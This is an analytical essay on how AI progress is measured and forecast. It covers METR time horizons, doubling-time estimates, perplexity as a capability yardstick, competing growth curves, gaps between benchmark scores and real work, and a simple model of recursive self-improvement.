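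Hours make an implausible scale of ability, even though they are equal intervals of time. METR estimates that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. In minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. It was also an advance of 1.3 doublings, which is much easier to believe as a measure of ability. One reason to prefer doublings, Lewis argues, is that the time people need also multiplies as tasks get harder for them. A doctoral student in mathematics might solve in an hour a problem that would take a beginner weeks. On this reading, exponential growth in the horizon corresponds to roughly linear growth in ability. A defender of the exponential view can reply that employers pay for work by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long may be about twice as useful. Lewis takes this argument seriously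 but doubts that the horizon tracks economic value closely.

Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by predicting when AI will reach a concrete milestone, because changing the scale does not change the date. In the table above, for example, the models reach 155 points, an eight-hour horizon and 89% success in the same month. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to tasks that take a person a month of work, or 167 hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does the same for tasks that take a working day, week, month and year (2,000 hours). It repeats the calculation with 10,000 random resamplings of the models to get a range of dates for each task length.

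Forecasting a milestone still requires choosing a curve. If the horizon rises from one hour to two in some period, two more periods would bring it to eight hours under exponential growth and four under linear growth. But forecasters can test that choice against past data without deciding what a unit of ability is. A bigger problem is that a 167-hour milestone lies far above 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable. Predicting it means assuming that the relationship between time and difficulty stays the same for tasks much longer than any in METR's set.

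### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which requires no test questions, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's average loss on text held back from training. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a fair coin toss.

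OpenAI measures each model's loss on its own private code after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". It also describes a proposal for companies to agree on limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

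Perplexity has the advantage that nobody has to write harder questions as models improve. Like the scaling laws, though, it doesn't measure how much ability a model gains when its loss falls, and it leaves out everything the model learns after pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, who was lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this second objection in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from a version of Epoch AI's index that includes Anthropic's own benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

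| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but their capability scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest capability score. Perplexity therefore cannot even rank models reliably when they differ in their later training.

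Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then fell steeply. The ECI and the time horizon rose a great deal during those three years. Some of the flat period in loss may be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. If a new method divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises by 11%, even if the model predicts the code just as well.

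Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress perplexity misses, using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose about half as fast as the best scores across all such models (52%, with a 95% interval of 35–75%). If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

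Kaplan adds that companies could shift their loss figures by changing how they train and test their models. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. A cap could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

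## Which curve has fitted the record so far?

Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons of leading models released between 2019 and early 2025 on a logarithmic axis. The points lay close to a straight line, which means the horizons grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months. According to METR, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

Later models have improved faster than that trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. Three doublings in 21 months would have brought the best models to about eight hours by November 2026, but by then they could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

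### METR's doubling times

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026, longer tasks added | about 3.6 months | 10× |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The three figures cover overlapping groups of models, and growth looks faster the later the starting date. If growth had followed a single exponential, all three doubling times would be roughly the same. METR's interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes 196.

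The choice of tasks explains only part of this. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024, so the acceleration was already present and the new tasks made it sharper. The older evidence was weaker, however, because the interval around the 165-day figure ran from 129 to 211 days and did not rule out the long-run rate.

METR's method does not build a trend into the results. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, which it adds only when plotting them. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested another possible weakness, METR's treatment of the human time for each task as exactly known. Allowing for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons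 were much less stable. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might affect the growth rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than average professionals would need. METR would then have underestimated the newest models' horizons relative to those of older models, and the true growth would be faster than its estimate.

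A single measurement at the top of the range is weak evidence of the current pace. METR first published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, then revised it in early March to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, after correcting a mistake in its statistical method. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 13 months of progress at the November rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, partly because METR often had to guess how long the longest tasks take people. In the January set, only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more had measured human completion times. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and added its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

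Kinniment and colleagues published the next revision in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that were more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the doubling time as 3.6 months and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can complete a task that takes a person a working week.

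A rough check supports that rate. In December 2025, METR published an estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Eleven months later, it reported a figure of one 40-hour week, which is three doublings longer, so each doubling took about 3.7 months. However, the two results come from different task sets, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 has a wide uncertainty interval.

### Eight curves and four measures

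Making a curve more flexible can improve its fit to past data, so in April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted results not used to fit them. It tested each curve on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

The curves mean something different for the time horizon than for the other measures, because Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of the horizon. If y is the natural logarithm of the horizon, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of y. The table gives that slope for each curve, where t is time and the other letters are constants.

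| Curve | Formula for y | Slope of y | Growth in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | b | Exponential |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | b₁ or b₂ | Two exponentials |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined lines | b₁, then perhaps b₂ | Exponential, with at most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | b + c + c ln t | Slightly faster than exponential |
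| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | b + 2ct | Superexponential |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | bp(t + t₀)^(p−1) | Superexponential |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | bce^(ct) | Double exponential |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | b/(t₀ − t)² | Infinite at date t₀ |

For the time horizon, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024. It measured each curve's error on models released in the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the procedure. It judged the curves mainly by their average error up to six months ahead. It ran this test on four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

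Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described the trend across these three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Measured in hours, the time horizon therefore moved from one exponential to a steeper one.

A line fitted across a jump in level is steeper than the trend on either side. METR's 89-day doubling time covers models released since 2024, a period that includes the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, so it may count a one-off gain as part of the continuing rate. The November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is consistent with this. The longer doubling time is poor evidence of a slowdown, though, because METR had also changed the tasks.

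The November figure also doesn't support the idea that doubling times keep shrinking. For that to be true, the slope would have to keep rising, but in the two-line description it rises only once. Epoch AI could not settle which description is right, because on each measure several of the continuously accelerating curves also predicted well. The two-line curve describes the past change in slope well, but it can't be used to predict the next one. It also has some advantage from hindsight, because nobody could have drawn its second line in January 2024, before the first reasoning models appeared.

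WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. The WeirdML index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in slope could have gone unnoticed.

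The three measures that sped up draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies have deliberately trained models on these subjects, and Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

### The S-curve that put the turning point in the past

Ge and colleagues' S-curve, which has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, fits METR's early estimates more closely than METR's own exponential does. They fitted it to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by minimising the average squared error in minutes. The typical error (the square root of that average) was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

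Squared error in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fit. On METR's original tasks, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 173. A curve that predicts half the true value for both misses the first by 2.7 minutes and the second by 86.5, so the squared error is about 1,000 times larger for the second. Even predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 would add only about 2 to the average squared error over the 15 models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon instead, so predicting half the true horizon counts as the same error for every model.

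The comparison therefore favoured the S-curve, which Ge and colleagues had fitted to minutes, over the exponential, which METR had fitted to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this means the two are not directly comparable, and that they measured the fit on the same data they used to choose the curve. The difference is also small compared with the measurement uncertainty. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

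Progress across those few recent models did seem to slow. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the best horizon rose from 94 to 173 minutes, a little less than one doubling in seven months. In minutes, the rise was close to linear, as it is in the middle of an S-curve. But when METR enlarged its task set in January, the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to o3's rose from 1.5 to 1.8, which shortened the doubling time between the two models from about 200 days to about 140.

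The S-curve also conflicts with the longer record. Its equation can be rearranged to give the growth rate as a share of the present level:

(1/y)(dy/dt) = k(1 − y/L)

The right-hand side falls from the start and reaches half of k at the inflection point. An S-curve's doubling time therefore lengthens throughout, but METR found that the doubling time had shortened since 2023. The fit in minutes hid this conflict because it gave the earlier models so little weight.

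Ge and colleagues also turned their idea of successive technologies into a formula, which treats a model's horizon as the product of the base model and reasoning:

h = γ₁b(d)[1 + γ₂r(d)]

Here d is the release date, b and r are S-curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. The second term in the brackets applies only to reasoning models. Multiplying makes sense if reasoning adds little to a weak base model but greatly improves a good one.

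They then proved a result about a simplified version, the product of k identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Well before its inflection point, each curve grows like e^x, so their product grows like e^(kx). Each curve that flattens lowers the growth rate by about one. With three technologies, the rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to zero. The product keeps rising for a long time and then stops, unless somebody invents a fourth technology.

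The growth rate can only fall in that simplified version too, so it can explain how an exponential might fade but not why the doubling time shortened in 2024. The two-part formula can explain the shortening, because the term in brackets stays near 1 until reasoning arrives and then climbs quickly. This fits well with Epoch AI's finding that the trend broke when reasoning models appeared. The two accounts differ on what happens next, since Epoch AI's second line keeps rising and the reasoning S-curve levels off.

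Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part formula and found inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Its typical error was about 14 minutes, compared with 54 for a version built from exponentials, again in raw minutes. The second date meant that their account could be tested within months.

### What later models did to the S-curve

Astral Codex Ten shows that the next model after the analysis was well off the curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here was 6 June 2025. The models on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had published horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve's ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes.

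METR had already measured a model above that level. In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. Ge and colleagues' data stopped at the previous record-holder. The Opus 4.5 result alone did not refute them, because its interval started at 110 minutes, below the ceiling. The interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours (318 minutes), which is above the ceiling. A 40-hour horizon is about twelve times the ceiling.

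The two-part formula had a better chance because it allowed growth to continue until the middle of 2026. But five months after the formula's second inflection point, METR's horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. A defender could say that another breakthrough had taken over from reasoning by then. That would support the theory only if someone identified the breakthrough independently of the chart. Otherwise, the theory can fit any further growth by adding another S-curve.

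Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They were partly right about the fragility. Extrapolating in early 2025 required an assumption about future methods that had to come from outside METR's data. S-curve forecasts are even more fragile, because early data barely constrain the curve's ceiling.

### How long does an unexplained trend last?

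Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lists the paper as his leading example of premature predictions that growth would flatten. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected new solar installations to level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise sooner than they did. For trends that nobody can explain, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that they last about as long again as they already have.

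The rule follows from assuming that an observer arrives at a random moment in a trend's life. There's an even chance that this moment falls in the first half, when more time remains than has passed. The median estimate of the remaining time is therefore the trend's present age, as Alexander says in one passage. Elsewhere he says the trend lasts that much longer "on average", which is not quite right, because the average of this distribution is infinite.

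The trend in METR's first chart was about six years old in March 2025, so the rule gave it a 78% chance of lasting the 20 months to November 2026. It did last, in the sense that growth had not slowed. One success at those odds is weak evidence for the rule. The S-curve's failure adds little, because almost any forecast of continued growth would have been more accurate.

The rule's result also depends heavily on when the trend began. If it started with GPT-2 in February 2019, it was almost eight years old in November 2026 and had about a 21% chance of ending within two years. But Epoch AI's best description suggests that the faster trend began with reasoning models in September 2024. That trend was only 26 months old, which makes the chance of its ending within two years 48%. Both calculations apply the rule correctly, and the rule doesn't specify which start date to use. Someone worried about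 whether AI will keep improving might use the first, and someone planning around a doubling time of under four months should use the second.

Alexander's cases are also hard to treat as a test because he selected forecasts that failed. His own example of the airspeed record shows that growth sometimes stops. Each generation of aircraft engine reached its limit and another replaced it, until the record stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a better technology. People also tend to study a trend once it has become spectacular, rather than at a random point.

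### Do other fields follow the same curve?

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across several fields to see whether its result held outside software. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different horizons. PulseAugur's *AI's autonomous task completion time horizon doubles every 7 months*, a summary of the study, gives doubling times of roughly four to seven months. Horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more for software and reasoning. They were much shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, but were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving was the exception, with a much slower trend.

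If two fields have similar doubling times, the weaker one stays behind by a fixed amount of time. A field whose horizon is 1/32 of the software horizon is five doublings behind, so if both double every five months, it would reach today's software horizon in about two years. A field with a longer doubling time, such as self-driving, falls further behind every year even if it grows exponentially. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a date projected from the software trend cannot apply to all of them.

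The comparison works only where someone can define success and time people achieving it. METR's November tests included AI research tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show a weakness in late 2026, but one round of tests cannot show how quickly it is shrinking, and the record for this kind of work is still too short to fit a curve to.

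## Do gains on tests show up in real work?

The trends in the ECI and the time horizon come mostly from tasks that a computer can mark. Automatic marking is cheap and consistent, so researchers can run hundreds of attempts for every model. But it requires someone to decide in advance exactly what counts as success, and much paid work includes making that decision.

METR listed five ways its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses them as evidence against METR's chart. In METR's tasks, a program scores every result, and the surroundings hardly change unless the AI changes them. The AI does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and can usually recover from a single mistake. METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and no model it tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.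 Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result.

Clean tasks can also make progress look faster than it is, as Epoch AI warned about its own results. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so companies train models most heavily on work that a computer can check. Tests of such work then measure the abilities that are improving fastest.

### Code that passes its tests

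Open-source projects allow a direct comparison between passing a test and doing the job, because their maintainers decide which changes to accept. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to AI agents, which are models that work through many steps by themselves. Staff checked one attempt at each task by hand for five kinds of fault, such as missing tests and poor documentation. The agents often wrote code that did its main job but needed more work before anyone could use it.

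In March, METR (2026) published a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. According to a summary on daily.dev, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Their acceptance rate was, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the automatic tests. They rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other parts of the program and sometimes for failing at the main task. There was weaker evidence that the acceptance rate was also improving more slowly than the test scores.

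METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. The agents were also from 2024 and 2025.

Halving a model's success rate makes a larger difference when the result is expressed as the length, in hours, of the tasks it can complete. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks but maintainers accept only 30% of its solutions. Its odds of success fall from 1.5 to 0.43. If the odds halve whenever tasks double in length, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks would have to be 3.5 times shorter for maintainers to accept 60% of its solutions.

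### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents succeed at work that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates, which count only tasks that the agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
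|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Ease of checking probably does not explain all of the gap, since engineers can test serving code too. The two kinds of task may also differ in length and in how much an agent has to know about OpenAI's systems.

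OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may have been affected by changes in the tasks researchers delegate, as well as by improvement in the models. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, success rates would rise even with the same models. If they began delegating harder tasks of the same length, the figures would understate the models' improvement.

An earlier instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company measured success up to July. An AI classifier judged the outcome of each task, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. That probably removed many of the hardest tasks to check, so even data from real work may favour verifiable tasks. The agents also needed a lot of help, as people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. OpenAI updated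 its method for the November comparison.

### Naam's ratios

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI is far less capable in real work than METR's chart and the forecasts based on it suggest. Naam uses models' ECI scores to estimate their 80% time horizons on METR's scale, meaning the length of task at which they would succeed 80% of the time. He compares these estimates with the equivalent horizons for work inside the companies, using OpenAI's November data and the document Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For matching models, the estimated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The same comparison using projections from *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

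Naam also projects a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal horizons, the projections for the companies' own models are 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

The success rates in the table above lead to a similar result. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two task-length ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October, the odds of success were 0.85 at 2.8 hours and 0.54 at 5.7 hours, so doubling the length cut the odds by 37%. If the odds change at the same rate for shorter tasks, they reach 4, or 80% success, at about 16 minutes.

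Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the ECI may not be the right index. The smaller ratios still hold if it isn't. METR's own November figure was a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter of that, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would be about 10 hours, which is longer than either projection for the companies' own models. The ratios of 133 and 177 are less certain because they depend on a projection of 26.7 hours.

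Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam replies that Anthropic has not published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Naam is right that outsiders cannot check how large any lead is. Such a lead could explain part of the larger ratios, which compare OpenAI and Google with the best models anywhere, but not why OpenAI's models do worse inside OpenAI than their own test scores suggest.

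The remaining objection, that some of the tasks were impossible, is stronger. A researcher might ask for a result the data cannot support, or for a change to a system the agent has no permission to alter. Such tasks lower the success rate at every task length, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to that. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the rough calculation above would give an 80% horizon of 34 minutes for the rest, instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would give about 78 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about sevenfold. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap, but they would have to be very common to account for all of it.

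Whose time is measured may matter as much, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers to do tasks on METR's code. Witkin adds that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. OpenAI's researchers already know their own systems, so if OpenAI's estimates of human time refer to people like them, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as ten hours or more on METR's scale. That difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold.

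Naam's ratios are therefore good evidence that an hour on METR's chart does not equal an hour of a researcher's work at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence of how far the models' real work falls short of their test results.

### A gap in level or in growth rate?

AI could be much worse at real work than at tests and still improve equally fast at both. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, performance on real work would stay about 18 months behind performance on tests. If real work improved more slowly, forecasts based on METR's chart would become steadily less accurate.

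Naam thinks the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Applying the rough calculation to both March and October shows that whether the gap is widening depends on the success rate chosen.

| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
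| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real-work tasks that agents complete 50% of the time grew almost as fast as it did on METR's tests, but the length they complete 80% of the time barely grew. The results differ because agents gained more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so their odds of success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. When the odds fall less steeply, the 80% length is further below the 50% length.

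The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the data, since they lie far outside its two-to-eight-hour range. If agents had done worse on the longer tasks in October, succeeding at 30% instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than twice as long. Results for shorter tasks would give a more reliable estimate. Still, slow progress at 80% would matter a great deal in practice, because people can leave an agent unsupervised only if it rarely fails. An agent that fails in new ways on short, routine jobs may take up more time than it saves.

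Errors in METR's human times could affect the growth rate as well as the level. Witkin suggests that specialists would finish METR's long tasks much faster than its contractors did, but could save little time on the very short ones. This would narrow the range of task lengths, so the doubling time would be longer than METR reports. The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test would have the opposite effect. Witkin also points out that about a third of the tasks in METR's largest collection have public solutions, which models may have memorised. This would make the models look better than they are, but it would make the trend look faster only if newer models benefited more.

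### Freelance projects

Gains have carried over to some paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

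The odds of matching a professional therefore rose about 27-fold. At OpenAI, the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose 2.9-fold in seven months, and at that rate they would rise about sevenfold in thirteen. So AI performance does not necessarily improve more slowly on work outside a laboratory than on work inside one, which counts against the expectation that test gains stay within tests.

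The freelance results also came in large steps. Anthropic gives scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between those models and Claude Fable 5.2 is about half of the total rise. Two dates are not enough to choose between growth curves, especially on a percentage scale. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects. Freelance clients usually supply a brief and describe the deliverable, so the agent has less to decide than in open-ended research.

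### Work that depends on judgement

In METR's November experiments, staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Test designs have still improved somewhat. According to Newsroom America, METR describes those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Whatever the bar is, reaching it evidently does not make a design useful to METR's staff. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero all year and not shown the improvement, just as percentage scores near their maximum don't show further gains.

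In interviews reported by The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers similarly criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's September figures show that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, even as researchers used them more for every kind of work. That may be because the agents have poor judgement, or because researchers choose to do the planning themselves.

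Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they nevertheless expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. Kapoor told reporters that METR's results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and he called for much more work of this kind.

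METR's experiments are better evidence that a chasm exists than that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to measure both kinds of work repeatedly on comparable scales, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. OpenAI's slow gains at 80% reliability are consistent with a growing chasm, but the rapid gains on freelance projects are harder to reconcile with one.

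Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. This could be true even if the chasm does not grow. If an agent completes 46% of its tasks unaided, someone still has to find out which ones it completed, and that takes an expert's time when no computer can check the answers.

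## Under what conditions would AI progress compound?

Better AI can help with the research that produces still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. This feedback loop could keep accelerating progress, or speed it up only temporarily. The outcome depends largely on how much more research each improvement takes than the one before.

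### The feedback loop

Let S be software efficiency, measured as the amount of research that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips. Let Q be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Suppose that

S = Q^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of Q. If r is 2, efficiency doubles whenever Q grows by 41%. If r is 0.8, Q has to grow by 138%.

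Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays the same. Research then accumulates at a rate proportional to efficiency:

dQ/dt = kS

Every doubling of S multiplies Q by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. AI systems also do that research twice as fast as they did during the last doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

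times as long as the one before. If a fixed number of people do the research instead, their speed never rises, and each doubling takes the full 2^(1/r) times as long. The table starts every case from a first doubling of 12 months.

| Who does the research | r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| AI | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| AI | 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
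| People | 0.8 | 12 | 28.5 | 67.9 | 161 |
| People | 1 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| People | 2 | 12 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 33.9 |

When AI does the research, the shape of growth depends on r. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, and with r = 2 any number of doublings would fit within 41 months. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential, and with r = 0.8 efficiency grows as the fourth power of time. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore holds only if r is greater than 1.

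Keeping the doubling time constant requires adding more researchers or more chips. If r is 1 and research effort triples every year, efficiency also triples every year. Steady exponential gains in software are therefore not evidence of a feedback loop, since growing budgets can produce them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Eth and Davidson (2025) among the studies finding that past software progress would not have sustained its own acceleration without further feedback.

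Even with r below 1, automating research could produce large gains. Suppose r is 0.8 and a company replaces its researchers with AI systems that do ten times as much work, so that the next doubling takes 1.2 months instead of 12. Although each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, 13 of them fit into the next four and a half years. That is an 8,000-fold gain, compared with about 23-fold at one doubling a year.

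### Estimates of the returns to research

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates (taken as logarithms). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates it with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

(1/S)(dS/dt) = θS^(−β)E^λ

Here E is current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers may make less than twice as much progress. The returns to research are r = λ/β, and the simpler model above is the case where λ is 1.

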